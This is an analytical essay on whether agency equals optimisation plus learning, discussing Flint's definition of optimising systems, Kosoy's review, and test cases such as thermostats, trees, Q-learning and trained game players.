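# Optimisation and Agency: Is an Agent an Optimiser That Learns, and Does It Matter for AI Risk?

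## What the claim says and where it comes from

"Optimisation" usually means a process that pushes some part of the world towards a narrow range of outcomes, and "agency" means a system's capacity to steer events towards a goal. The two meanings are nearly the same, and discussions of the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often switch between the words. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people want), has argued that they should stand for different things. On Kosoy's account, an optimising system steers one particular world towards an outcome, while an agent can steer any world in a class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in.

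Two robots in a maze show the contrast. An engineer gives one robot a table that lists which way to move from each square of a particular maze to reach the exit. This robot gets out from wherever it starts, even if someone moves it to another square along the way, but in a different maze the same table drives it into the walls. The other robot has no table. It explores, keeps track of dead ends, and finds its way out of almost any maze. Both robots reliably reach their target from many starting points, but only the explorer is an agent in Kosoy's sense.

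### Flint's optimising systems

Kosoy drew the distinction in response to Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), in which Flint asks what a computer program that minimises a function has in common with a team of people building a house. Flint defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to evolve towards a small set of configurations (the target set) from any configuration in a larger set (the basin of attraction), and that keeps this tendency when something disturbs it along the way. A configuration is a complete arrangement of the system's parts. If a building crew is sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint, the contents of the chamber will tend towards a finished house, and if someone removes a wall, the crew will put it back. Billiard balls in motion have no such tendency, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest.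 Neither does a satellite, which stays in its new orbit after a push.

Flint's clearest example is a short program that finds the square root of two. The program keeps an estimate, *x*, and adjusts it to make (*x*² − 2)² as small as possible. This function is zero exactly when *x*² equals 2. Starting from *x* = 1, the program computes the function's slope, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and subtracts one thousandth of it from *x*. At *x* = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004. The program repeats this step until the slope is close to zero, when *x* is about 1.41421.

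If somebody uses a debugger to overwrite *x* with 3 while the loop is running, the program still gets back to the same root. Most software would crash or return a wrong answer after such a change. Here the slope at 3 is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916, and later steps bring *x* back down to the root. The program needs a different number of steps and has no record of the change.

Flint takes the basin of attraction to be every number that the computer can represent, which is too broad. An estimate of exactly 0 stays at 0, because the slope there is zero. An estimate of −1 leads to the negative root. If the estimate starts above about 22.4, each step overshoots by more than the last and the estimate diverges. These exceptions don't undermine the definition, because Flint holds that every basin has an edge beyond which the system no longer returns.

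Flint applies the definition to the whole physical system: the computer, the program and the number in its memory. The definition does not require an optimiser, meaning a separate part that steers the rest. Some systems contain one, but on Flint's view others, such as a growing tree, cannot be divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised.

Flint compares optimising systems by three properties. Robustness is the variety and size of the disturbances a system can absorb while still tending towards its target. Duality is how far we can separate the part that steers from the part it steers, as we can separate a robot from the vase it moves. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change, such as altering a few bits in the robot's memory, can turn the system towards a different target.

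Flint emphasises that robustness comes in degrees. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes unless a barrier stops it. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier, so the system with the robot withstands many disturbances that the ball and valley alone would not. Flint therefore places both systems on one continuous scale.

Flint also sorts intelligent systems into nested sets. The widest set, AI services, comes from Eric Drexler, who has argued that AI consists largely of services, such as recognising faces in photographs, and that goal-directed agents make up only a tiny part of the possible designs. Flint puts optimising systems inside the set of AI services, and goal-directed agents inside the set of optimising systems. In Flint's examples, a network that identifies faces is only an AI service, a tree is an optimising system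 but not an agent, and a robot that carries a ball to a chosen spot is an agent. The nesting is flawed because a tree is not an AI service, so the set of AI services cannot contain all optimising systems. Kosoy based an objection on this flaw.

### Kosoy's review

LessWrong, an online forum where much early writing on AI alignment appeared, holds an annual retrospective in which users reassess old posts. Kosoy reviewed Flint's essay for the *2020 Review*, whose discussion phase closed on 11 January 2022. Kosoy's review, which won a $200 prize from the organisers, is short, and the formula takes up one paragraph of it.

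Kosoy first considers the definition and finds little new in it. Dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of states that change over time by fixed rules, already has the concept of an attractor, a set of states that a system moves towards from a wide range of starting points and stays near after a slight disturbance. Flint had acknowledged the connection, but was unsure whether the theory covers systems that converge in some respects and not in others, such as a ball that always ends at the bottom of the valley but may be at any temperature there. Kosoy replies that textbooks already cover this case, in which the attractor is a surface within the space of states instead of a single point.

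Kosoy also calls the clause about disturbances redundant. If a push leaves the system inside the basin, the resulting state is just another starting point from which the system moves toward the target. The argument is sound for a single push, such as overwriting the estimate in the square-root program. It is less clearly sound for disturbances that never stop, because a steady run of small pushes can keep a system away from its target indefinitely, or move it out of the basin, even if each push would be harmless on its own.

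Kosoy's main objection is that the definition leaves out something essential to AI. Flint said that goal-directed agents differ from optimising systems in general but, in Kosoy's view, did not explain how. Kosoy offers "one way to formulate the difference", which is "agency = optimization + learning", and explains it as a contrast between one universe and a class of universes. Kosoy says the idea already underlies all of the theory of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns to earn reward by acting), is implicit in a well-known measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, and is what the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky means by calling intelligence "cross-domain".

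A defender of Flint could answer that the omission isn't real, because the walls of a maze are also part of the configuration. If we treat the explorer robot and its maze as a single physical system, and include every arrangement of the walls in the basin of attraction, the robot's success in many mazes becomes one very wide basin, wider than the table robot's. On this reading, Flint's scale of robustness already covers what Kosoy calls learning.

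This defence has some merit, but Flint's notion of robustness does not distinguish moving the robot within a maze from rebuilding the maze around it, and that distinction is needed to tell the robots apart. To recover it, one has to pick out the robot, hold it fixed, and vary everything else, which means abandoning the view of the system as an undivided whole and already using Kosoy's notion of an agent. So the formula looks more like a particular way of dividing the system within Flint's framework, which Flint did not use, than a discovery the framework cannot express.

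Kosoy also objects to representing a goal as a target set, though Kosoy describes this point as less central than the one about learning. A target set only divides configurations into those inside it and those outside. Kosoy thinks a utility function suits agents better because it assigns every state a number, so states can be better or worse by degrees. Yudkowsky's older measure of optimisation is also graded. It is based on how improbable an outcome at least as good would have been by chance, so a result that one random try in a million would match counts as about 20 bits of optimisation. The points about goals and learning are connected, because a system that does not know which world it is in cannot be certain what its actions will bring about. It may have to choose between a safe middling result and a gamble on a very good or very bad one, and that choice depends on how much better one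 outcome is than another, which a target set does not specify.

The review then turns to two applications Flint proposed. One is embedded agency, a research topic developed by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, which concerns agents made of the same stuff as the world they act on. Most formal models are dualistic, meaning that they separate the agent from the world and let only actions and observations pass between them. Flint suggested that many of the puzzles of embedded agency come from starting with the "optimizer" and would become easier if one started with the optimising system. Kosoy thinks this discards the hard part of the topic, which is defining learning without dualism.

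The objection also applies to Kosoy's own formula, because speaking of an agent that might find itself in any of several worlds already separates the agent from the world. Kosoy was aware of this difficulty and mentioned having recently addressed it. This most likely refers to infra-Bayesian physicalism, the subject of a podcast interview a few months later, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). In the interview, Kosoy described the underlying theory, infra-Bayesianism, as a way to analyse learning when one cannot assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. An agent inside the world is almost necessarily in that position, because it is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete model of it.

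The claim's other application is to the nesting of AI services, optimising systems and agents. Kosoy asks for an example of an AI system that optimises without being an agent, and points out that Flint supplied only a tree. The square-root program comes close, although few people would call it AI. Kosoy agrees with Flint that dangerous systems are a much wider class than the systems engineers set out to build as agents, but gives a different reason. Kosoy holds that agency can arise in a system nobody designed to have it, and that this is hard to avoid once the system is powerful enough to change the course of history. If so, the danger can be explained without a middle tier of AI systems that optimise but are not agents.

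Flint does not appear to have answered the review, but had already responded to versions of both its main points in the discussion that followed the essay's publication in 2020. Asked whether a galaxy with a black hole at its centre counts as an optimising system, Flint said yes, and granted that the definition was not yet a good account of agency. When the researcher Rohin Shah proposed measuring an AI's generality by the number and variety of tasks it can solve, Flint approved and added a condition very close to Kosoy's, that the AI should also solve each task across a broad range of environments.

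Flint conceded less about graded goals. A commenter had raised the goal of travelling as fast as possible, which has a direction but no final state. Flint agreed that a target set cannot capture this goal, but worried that using an ordering of states would make the definition too broad, because someone can invent an ordering that any given system appears to move up. Flint wanted to keep the idea of a system that returns to its course when disturbed.

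### Policies, environments and two senses of learning

Kosoy's formula uses terms from reinforcement learning. An environment, or world, is everything outside the system that its actions affect and its observations come from. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of observations and actions. The table robot's policy depends only on the square it currently sees. The explorer's policy depends on the whole history, so it may turn left on its first visit to a junction and right on its second. An environment class is the set of environments that the system might face and across which we judge its success. In these terms, an agent is a system with a single policy that does well in every environment of some class.

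Whether something counts as an agent depends on the class of environments, which Kosoy's review does not specify. The table robot passes if the class contains only the one maze, but nothing passes if it contains every conceivable environment, because some environments contain traps, meaning irreversible mistakes that a newcomer cannot foresee. Kosoy sets traps aside in a footnote. Agency in this sense is relative to a class and comes in degrees, so saying only that something "is an agent" leaves out which environments it can handle and how well.

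The word "learning" can mislead even more. In an exchange about how to define intelligence, Kosoy explained the intended meaning: "I only mean that the true environment is initially unknown." Kosoy added that this assumes nothing about how the algorithm works internally. Learning in this wide sense is a fact about how a policy performs across environments, and many different mechanisms can produce it. Kosoy mentions posterior sampling, in which a program maintains beliefs about which environment it is in, picks one environment at random in proportion to those beliefs, and follows the best policy for it before updating. Such a program need not try an action it already believes would be disastrous, so learning in the wide sense is not the same as trial and error. Kosoy accepted that it also includes ordinary Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities on evidence.

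Read literally, the wide sense of "learning" covers even a policy that remembers almost nothing. A robot that keeps one hand on the right-hand wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary. It builds no map and doesn't improve at anything, but it succeeds in a large class of mazes without knowing which one it is in. One could treat this as an objection to the definition, or conclude that such mazes are too easy to be interesting. Either way, meeting the definition implies less about an agent's internal workings than the word "learning" suggests.

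In machine learning, "learning" usually has a narrower meaning, which is that a system changes its stored parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, in response to data. A system can learn in either sense without learning in the other. A network trained in one maze until it always finds the exit has learned in the narrow sense, but after training it may be no more adaptable than the table. A policy whose parameters no longer change can still cope with mazes it has never met, because its actions depend on what it has observed since it entered. A language model does something similar when it picks up the rules of a new game from a description in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Kosoy's formula concerns the wide sense, so a model's fixed weights are no reason to deny that it is an agent.

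Two questions remain open. The first is whether success across many worlds is what separates agents from other optimising systems, as the formula says, or whether the difference is planning, a model of the world or some other internal feature. The second is whether the answer matters for AI risk. Kosoy thinks it matters a great deal, because a category of "optimization risks" that ignored learning would have to include pandemics, the collapse of the vacuum and runaway warming. *Defining optimization*, an undated research page on agent foundations (the theoretical study of what agents are), attributes the danger of powerful AI to its ability to optimise its environment strongly, and notes that researchers have not yet agreed on a formal definition of an optimising system. If the danger comes from that ability, learning matters only so far as it makes a system better at optimising.

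## Test cases: rocks, trees, evolution and trained game players

One way to check a definition of agency is to apply it to things people already have opinions about. Almost everyone thinks a carpenter is an agent and a rock is not. A definition that contradicts either judgement doesn't capture what people mean by the word, unless there is a good reason to revise that judgement.

Test cases can't settle whether a concept is useful. In physics, a person who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it. This clashes with ordinary speech, but physicists keep the definition because it helps them calculate. Similarly, a definition of agency could be worth keeping even if it conflicts with a few considered judgements, and one that matches them all could still pick out nothing that matters.

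Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, has challenged definitions under which a system optimises for a goal if the world does better by that goal than it would if someone removed the system or scrambled its parts at random. He thinks such definitions get two cases wrong. A bottle cap counts as optimising for keeping water in the bottle, because the water would spill or evaporate without it. A person's liver counts as optimising for the person's bank balance, because someone without a working liver would soon stop earning.

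In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan challenges the same definitions with the opposite kind of counterexample, optimisers that fail the test. These are modelled on a thought experiment by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in which a person acts freely although a hidden device would have forced the same act if the person had decided against it. In the optimisation version, a robot carries a ball to the bottom of a valley while a second robot stands by to do the job if the first breaks down. Removing the first robot would not change where the ball ends up, so it fails the test, even though it is clearly doing the optimising.

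### From the rock to the thermostat

Flint's definition is better at excluding the bottle cap. It requires an optimising system to move from a wide range of states into a narrower one. A rock on a beach doesn't qualify because it stays as it is. The bottle cap doesn't qualify either, because the water starts inside the bottle and the target is for it to be inside the bottle, so the range of states doesn't narrow. A molecule placed outside also has no tendency to go back in.

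In *The ground of optimization*, Flint counts a person trying to make money, together with the surrounding economy, as an optimising system. The liver is a necessary part of that system, but Flint rejects the question of whether the liver does the optimising, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. The liver's role is clearer in a smaller system, made up of the liver and the blood, whose target is a normal sugar level. The liver stores sugar when the blood has too much and releases it when the blood has too little, so the system tends towards that target.

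Kosoy's formula also seems to exclude the rock. In a 2019 online discussion of how people use the word "agency", Kosoy wrote that a rock is definitely not an agent because it learns nothing about its environment, and doubted that it even has inputs and outputs. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, so it reduces the flow of water as well as any valve could. In a wider pipe, it would let the water past. The formula is meant to exclude things like this, which succeed in one world but fail in similar ones.

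The difficulty comes from easy goals. Abel, Barreto and colleagues point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that one can credit a rock with the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. It achieves this in a huge variety of worlds, with no information about which one it is in. Similarly, if a ball's goal is to get lower, it rolls to the bottom of any smooth valley without anyone having to adapt it to the shape of the slope.

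The thermostat makes the problem harder to dismiss. A house with a heater and a thermostat is an optimising system while it has power, because if someone opens a window on a cold day and then shuts it, the temperature returns to the setting. The same thermostat will work in a hundred other houses with different walls, heaters and weather, although nothing inside it differs from house to house. Under a literal reading of the formula, the thermostat is an agent across that class of houses.

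Most people would resist this. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives the usual reason, that a thermostat has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives and "merely reacts". But Kosoy's formula doesn't take a device's internal workings into account.

Kenton and colleagues suggest a change that distinguishes the thermostat from an agent without examining its internals. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler. When the room is too cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on, the room gets colder, and the cooler stays on. A slightly better device would try the switch both ways, remember what happened, and work with either a heater or a cooler.

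The example suggests that the formula should require a class of worlds so varied that no system could succeed in all of them by responding only to what it currently observes. The rock, the ball and the thermostat then fail. So does the maze robot that keeps one hand on the wall, because free-standing walls can send it round in circles forever. The explorer robot, which remembers the passages it has tried, succeeds. Kosoy did not state this restriction, but without it almost every feedback device satisfies the formula.

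Whether the robot in Flint's example of a ball in a valley is an agent in Kosoy's sense depends on its program. A robot with a fixed response to one kind of barrier is only a more elaborate thermostat, but one that can work out how to get the ball past an unfamiliar obstacle is an agent. Either kind of robot adds a weakness to the system, because a single flipped bit in its memory may disable it.

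One reader of Filan's original essay imagined a superintelligent bottle cap that has its own manufacturing equipment and is determined to stay on the bottle. An ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances, but the intelligent one would stay on even if people tried hard to remove it. The reader proposed using this difference to tell real optimisers from bottle caps. Kosoy distinguishes agents from optimisers in a very similar way, so the two may have been drawing the same distinction under different names.

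### Trees, ants and evolution

Flint analyses a tree by imagining a sealed plot a hundred metres long, wide and high, containing soil, air and one tree. Whether the tree starts as a seed, a sapling or half-grown, the contents of the plot tend towards a full-sized tree. The tree keeps growing if someone cuts off a branch, and it can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts through the old one. Flint rejects the idea that the DNA is the part that does the optimising, because DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the water and nutrients that the rest of the tree collects.

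This makes Kosoy's formula awkward to apply, because we have to hold one part fixed and vary the rest. The natural choice is to fix the seed and vary the soil, light and climate, and a tree does well on that test. Flint remarks that no man-made system of the time could gather and use resources so flexibly in such a wide range of environments. This is nearly the property that Kosoy says the concept of an optimising system leaves out.

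Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether plants learn or just carry a large stock of ready-made responses. In *Are Plants Cognitive*, Segundo Ortin and Calvo argue against the view that plants respond to their immediate conditions in a hardwired, inflexible way. They cite evidence of anticipation, learning and memory, and conclude that plants are literally cognitive agents. If they are right, the tree fails as Flint's standard example of an optimising system that is not an agent. Otherwise, a tree is more like a thermostat with a very large number of settings.

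An ant colony is an easier case. Ants that find food leave a scent on the way home, and other ants follow the stronger scents and add to them. The colony settles on a good route to the food even though no ant had a map, with the scent serving as a memory. If someone blocks the route, the colony finds another, so it is an optimising system. It is also an agent to some degree, because it finds food in places it has never encountered. Kosoy judged in 2019 that a colony is probably "a little agentic", since it can learn something.

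Evolution is a more disputed case. It is an optimising system when conditions hold steady. In a flask with a constant dose of an antibiotic, populations of bacteria that start with very different mixtures of genes will tend to become resistant, provided they survive. In the wild, climates, predators and rivals keep changing, so the traits that selection favours change too.

Kosoy called evolution an agent, "even if not a very powerful one", presumably because variation and selection produce fins in water and wings in air without the environment being specified in advance, and the population's genes store the results. Kosoy later used pandemics as an example of optimisation without learning, which is hard to reconcile with this view because bacteria evolve. In *We are confused about agency*, a debate among researchers who study the foundations of agency, one participant quickly judged a similar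 list of cases, calling an ant swarm an agent, evolution not an agent, and a thermostat either a very weak agent or not one at all. The same participant thought that agents are a loose cluster of things that share properties such as learning and planning, and preferred discussing those properties to classifying borderline cases.

### Training and what it leaves behind

Kosoy's most consequential judgements in the 2019 comment concern game-playing AI. Kosoy held that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, is an agent but the policy it produces is not.

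Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how the method works. The algorithm keeps a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every situation *s* and action *a*, which is its estimate of the total reward that will follow if it takes that action in that situation. After each step it computes an error:

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward from the step, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and *γ* is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The algorithm then changes the old estimate by a fraction of the error.

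Suppose a robot is two steps from the exit of a maze and earns 10 points for reaching it. All the estimates start at zero, *γ* is 0.9, and the robot corrects half of each error. On its first successful run, the estimate for the last step rises from 0 to 5, and the estimate for the step before it stays at 0. On the second run, the earlier step leads to a situation now worth 5, so its error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and its estimate rises to 2.25. Credit for the exit moves back one step at a time until the robot has a good estimate for every square on the way.

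When training stops, Q-learning leaves a table of moves like the table robot's. So although Q-learning can master any maze in a large class, the policy it produces can master only one. Butlin describes a system that used a neural network in place of the table and reached human-level performance at Atari games. Its designers trained it separately on each game, and when they trained it on a new game, it lost the ability to play the old one.

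Flint's definition covers both the algorithm and the finished policy, because someone can move the robot in the middle of either process and it will still get to the exit. The algorithm is more robust, however. If somebody overwrites part of the table while Q-learning is running, later runs repair the damage, whereas a finished table stays damaged.

Kosoy treated AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, in the same way. Together with its training loop it is "a sort of agent", because it could in principle learn other games, but it is not an agent when disconnected from the loop.

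Kosoy's verdict on the disconnected AlphaGo depends on the restriction that the thermostat made necessary, which Kosoy never spelled out. Without that restriction, one could object that AlphaGo steers a large class of worlds, if each opponent counts as a different world, because it beats many opponents without being told which one it is facing. The restriction excludes this class because a player strong enough to win from the position on the board hardly needs to find out who the opponent is.

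The table applies both definitions to each case, and lists Kosoy's own verdict where the 2019 comment gave one.

| Case | Optimising system, by Flint's definition? | Agent, by Kosoy's formula with learning in the wide sense? | Kosoy's verdict in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | Only for trivial goals | No |
| Bottle cap | No | No | None given |
| Liver, with income as the goal | The question has no answer | No | None given |
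| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | Only across smooth valleys | None given |
| Ball, valley and robot | Yes, more robustly | Yes, if the robot can handle unfamiliar obstacles | None given |
| Tree | Yes | Disputed | None given |
| Thermostat in a house | Yes | Only where the heater heats | None given |
| Ant colony | Yes | Yes, to a small degree | A little |
| Evolution | Yes, in steady conditions | Yes, weakly | Yes, but not a powerful one |
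| Q-learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The policy Q-learning produces | Yes, in its own environment | No, if it is a fixed table | No |
| AlphaGo with its training loop | Yes | Yes, across games | A sort of agent |
| AlphaGo alone | Yes | Only if opponents count as worlds | No |

Kosoy wondered in the same comment whether "intelligence" might be a better word than "agency" for this concept. The person Kosoy was answering replied that the claim was obviously right with "intelligence" and obviously wrong with "agency". Some of the disagreement over these cases is probably only about the label.

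### Where the knowledge comes from

Kosoy argued for tying agency to learning. A system that doesn't learn can pursue a goal effectively only if it has hard-coded knowledge of its environment. In a complex environment, that knowledge is likely to come only from learning algorithms earlier in the chain of causes.

The philosopher Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, supports the argument with some arithmetic. A program that has to reach a target on an *n* × *n* grid, and that stores the best route for every possible position of the target, needs *n*² − 1 routes. If walls can also appear on any square, it needs routes for every possible layout. Each square either has a wall or doesn't, so the number of layouts is 2 to the power *n*², not *e* to the power *n*² as Räz states. On a 10 × 10 grid, that is about 10³⁰ layouts, far too many to store.

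Räz describes a learning program that solved a maze of six squares by nine. It received a reward only at the exit and shared the credit among its earlier moves, with more for the recent ones. It needed several hundred steps to get out at first and about 15 after training, when the shortest route took 14.

A short search routine can solve every one of those 10³⁰ layouts with no stored routes and no training, but it needs the locations of the walls. It can explore to find them, which is learning in Kosoy's wide sense, or somebody can give it a map, which contains knowledge that the map-maker had to find out. The example therefore supports Kosoy's view that the choice is between learning and prior knowledge.

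The argument shows only that if something copes well with a complex world, there is probably learning somewhere, either in the thing itself or in whatever produced it. A spider can spin its first web without practice because its ancestors' successes and failures shaped its nervous system. We can infer from the web that a learning process took place, and Kosoy counts evolution as one, but we can't infer whether the spider is an agent. We would need a further premise to conclude that learning is part of agency.

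If, as Kosoy holds, a policy is no longer an agent once training ends, then an agent must be able to learn now, and having learned in the past is not enough. Kenton and colleagues mostly agree. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat considered alone fails this test, but it passes when considered together with its designers, who would have built it differently for a different heater. Kenton and colleagues also count the training process as an agent and say that the trained policy, "in general", is not.

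The view that agency ends with training conflicts with the wide sense of learning, which a frozen policy can satisfy if its actions depend on what it has observed. For instance, the language model in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) never changes, but it experiments on a business database, writes down rules for how the records affect one another, and revises those rules when the database starts to behave differently. The view that agency ends with training rules out calling this system an agent, which the wide sense allows.

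The conflict is probably less deep than it looks. The essay Kosoy was answering had described the policy left by Q-learning as a large lookup table. A table that responds only to the current situation can't adapt, so the two criteria give the same result for it. They give different results only for policies with some form of memory. It seems best to accept the 2019 verdict for tables but reject it as a general rule, because whether anyone is still changing a system's parameters is a fact about its mechanism, and Kosoy's wide sense was supposed to be neutral about mechanisms.

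Abel and colleagues would say that no fact settles the matter, because they conclude that whether a system is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour an observer decides to count. A policy that always gives the same response to the same input, for example, looks fixed if we look at the rule and adaptive if we look at the changing outputs. This is a fair criticism of the word "adaptive" on its own. It applies less to Kosoy's formula, because once we have specified a class of environments and a standard of success, a given policy either meets the standard or doesn't.

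### Control and learning

Räz argues that nothing can be an agent unless it has itself learned, which is a stronger claim than Kosoy's. An agent must control its actions, and to do so it must own the mechanism that produces them. It can come to own that mechanism only by learning. On this view, a newborn baby is not yet an agent, and becomes one "by pushing the world, and by noting how the world pushes back". Räz's notion of agency is thin, requiring neither consciousness nor explicit reasons.

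He develops the argument with a simple learning program called projective simulation. In one game, an attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves, and the program has to block the attacker by moving the same way. The program starts with a weight of 1 on each possible response to each arrow, and chooses a response with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total for that arrow. Each success adds 1 to the weight of the response used. The right response to an arrow starts with a probability of 1/2, rises to 2/3 after one success, and reaches 9/10 after eight. In a variant with forgetting, all the weights also drift back towards 1.

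Räz compares this program with one that has the correct responses built in and blocks every attack from the start, and another that always guesses at random. He denies that either is an agent, because the designers determine what the first does and chance determines what the second does. The learning program's early moves are not actions either, for the same reason. Its later moves are rudimentary actions, because its probabilities now come from its own history with the attacker.

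After 250 rounds, the meaning of the arrows reverses. The hard-wired program, which had always succeeded, now always fails. The success rate of one version of the learning program falls from above 90 per cent to below 10 per cent, then recovers. So far, Kosoy's formula and Räz's thesis lead to the same conclusions.

Kosoy's formula and Räz's view give different results for a fourth program, which Räz calls an improved hard-wired model. It tries one response to each arrow, sticks with it if it works, and switches if it doesn't. It handles either meaning of the arrows, and the reversal, at least as well as the learning program does. It succeeds in two worlds without prior information about which one it is in, which no program that responded only to the current arrow could do. By Kosoy's formula, it is therefore an agent over that small class of worlds. Räz says it is not an agent, because its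 designers fixed in advance its response to every possible history.

But this reason applies to the learning program too. Its designers chose the starting weights and the rule for changing them, and these fix its chance of making each response after every possible history. Räz admits that the designers choose the rule and the structure of the program, and says that more flexible programs do more of this work themselves. He distinguishes the improved model because its designers foresaw what would happen in the game and built in the answers. But this distinction depends on what the designers had in mind. Two teams could write the same code, one foreseeing the reversal and the other not, and it would be strange if only one of them had built an agent.

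Räz replies to several objections to his method. One is that a program that runs on probabilities raises the dispute over whether free action is compatible with determinism. He answers that the program can run in a deterministic or an indeterministic world, and that learning matters equally in both. Another objection is that such programs are too unlike people to teach us anything about agency. He grants the danger, and wants researchers to check any hypothesis from the model against studies of humans and animals. He thinks the method is worth the risk because researchers can watch the program acquire control as its designers give it up, whereas Frankfurt-style thought experiments start with an agent and take control away.

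He also considers the objection that the program is too crude to act. He replies that crudeness is a matter of degree, and that the hard-wired and random programs fail because they could never acquire a mechanism of their own, not because they are crude. This reasonable reply leads him to make agency depend on the environment, much as Kosoy does. In a version of the game with arrows in four directions, each arrow comes in a colour that never appears again. The basic program treats every arrow as new and never does better than chance, while a version that can group arrows by direction learns to respond correctly. Räz concludes that only the version that groups arrows is an agent in this environment. He also denies agency to a program that runs so slowly that the world changes before it can learn anything.

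### A duplicate that has learned nothing

Like Räz, the philosopher Fred Dretske made learning a condition of agency, and Daniel Dennett raised an objection that bears on both. Dretske thought that behaviour counts as action when an internal state that indicates something about the world causes it, and when learning set up this connection between state and behaviour because of what the state indicates. A bird that has learned to eat red pellets meets the condition. Dennett asked why learning has to set up the connection, when evolution or a designer could produce the same one.

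The obvious answer to why agents must be able to learn is that otherwise thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin calls this answer simple but unsatisfying. It shows that the requirement excludes the right cases, but doesn't explain why learning should be what matters. Thermostats and flowers also lack flexibility, and perhaps that is the real reason to exclude them.

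The case of an exact duplicate distinguishes between these explanations. Suppose lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules there form a perfect copy of a skilled carpenter. Philosophers call this copy the swampman, after a thought experiment by Donald Davidson. It has all the carpenter's skills without having learned them, so it walks to the workshop, plans the day's work, and changes the plan when a board splits.

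Under Räz's thesis, the copy is not an agent when it first picks up a saw, although it could become one by learning from what happens next. Butlin, who also requires a history of learning, thinks this consequence is correct. Under Kosoy's formula, the copy is an agent immediately, because it can do whatever the carpenter can do in every environment the carpenter could face. The case doesn't undermine Kosoy's argument about hard-coded knowledge, which says only that such knowledge is likely to come from learning, because a lightning strike is extremely unlikely to produce it.

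Butlin and Kosoy also disagree about trained networks, for the same reason. Kosoy's 2019 comment says that a policy stops being an agent when training ends. Butlin says that it remains one, because its outputs still result from a learning process that was sensitive to the consequences of actions. He also concludes that a network can play exactly as an agent does without being one, which many people will find harder to accept. If engineers recorded a trained game player's move in every situation and trained a second network to copy those moves, the two would play identically. Butlin denies that the second network is an agent, because its training rewarded matching the record and took no account of where the moves led.

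The motive behind this is sensible. Butlin wants to explain what makes something a system's goal, so that we can say when the system has succeeded or failed by its own standard. A history of learning might ground such a standard, as natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood. Räz wants to know when an action is "up to" the one who performs it. A mechanism's origin may well be relevant to questions like these.

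A system's history is not relevant to what it will do. If a random number generator happened to produce a file identical to a trained network's, that would be a closer parallel to the swampman than copying the trained file to another computer, because a copy still owes its parameters to the original training. The random network and the trained one would respond identically to every input, and would succeed and fail in the same environments, but on a strict historical view only the trained one would be an agent. Anyone deciding whether it was safe to switch on the random network would need to know what it can do, and its lack of training would be no reason to think it safe.

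## Other accounts of what separates agents from optimisers

If a system's history doesn't settle whether it is an agent, we have to judge the system as it is now. Kosoy looks at the range of worlds in which the system would succeed. Other researchers have looked at whether it uses feedback, how it compares its options, what parts it has, or how an observer describes it.

### Feedback

In another 2020 essay, *Feedback is central to agency*, published shortly before the one Kosoy reviewed, Flint suggests that an agent is a device that forms a loop with the world, so that its behaviour depends on the consequences of its earlier behaviour. Flint illustrates this with two cars. If engineers know the exact route, they can hard-code every turn. But a car that has to avoid other vehicles in unpredictable places needs sensors. When a vehicle comes too close on the right, the car moves a little to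 the left, which changes what its sensors detect and so what it does next.

Flint calls the car with the hard-coded route non-adaptive and the car with sensors adaptive. Thermostats are adaptive too. Actual self-driving cars also simulate many plans for the next few seconds or minutes and look for one that makes progress without a crash. Flint calls this a two-level adaptive system, because the search for a plan is a feedback loop inside the larger loop between the car and the traffic.

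Flint's account is close to Kosoy's. Flint values feedback because it lets a device reach its target in many different environments, and accepts that a device built for one environment can work without it. The two accounts differ on the thermostat, which has feedback but learns nothing about the house it is in.

Whether feedback without inference can count as learning depends on what the device retains. Suppose it is 0° outside, the target is 20°, and a heating controller supplies one kilowatt for every degree the room is below the target. In a house that loses 0.1 kilowatts for each degree it is warmer than the outside, the room settles at about 18.2°, where heat gained equals heat lost. In a draughty house that loses 0.3 kilowatts per degree, it settles at about 15.4°. The controller responds only to the current temperature, so the room never reaches the target in either house.

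Engineers fix this with a PID controller, a common device that Flint lists among the adaptive systems. The "I" stands for "integral", a running total of past shortfalls. The controller adds heat in proportion to this total, which keeps growing until the room reaches 20°. By then the total is large enough for the heater to supply two kilowatts in the first house and six in the draughty one. The total has come to match the heat each house needs, although the controller has no hypotheses about houses.

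That seems enough to count as learning in Kosoy's wide sense, though only about a single fact. If someone swaps the heater for a cooler, the total keeps growing and the room keeps getting colder. So feedback counts as learning when it leaves behind something that depends on which world the device is in and improves its later behaviour. Räz also requires that past experience influence present behaviour, although he thinks a system can meet that condition without having learned or gained control.

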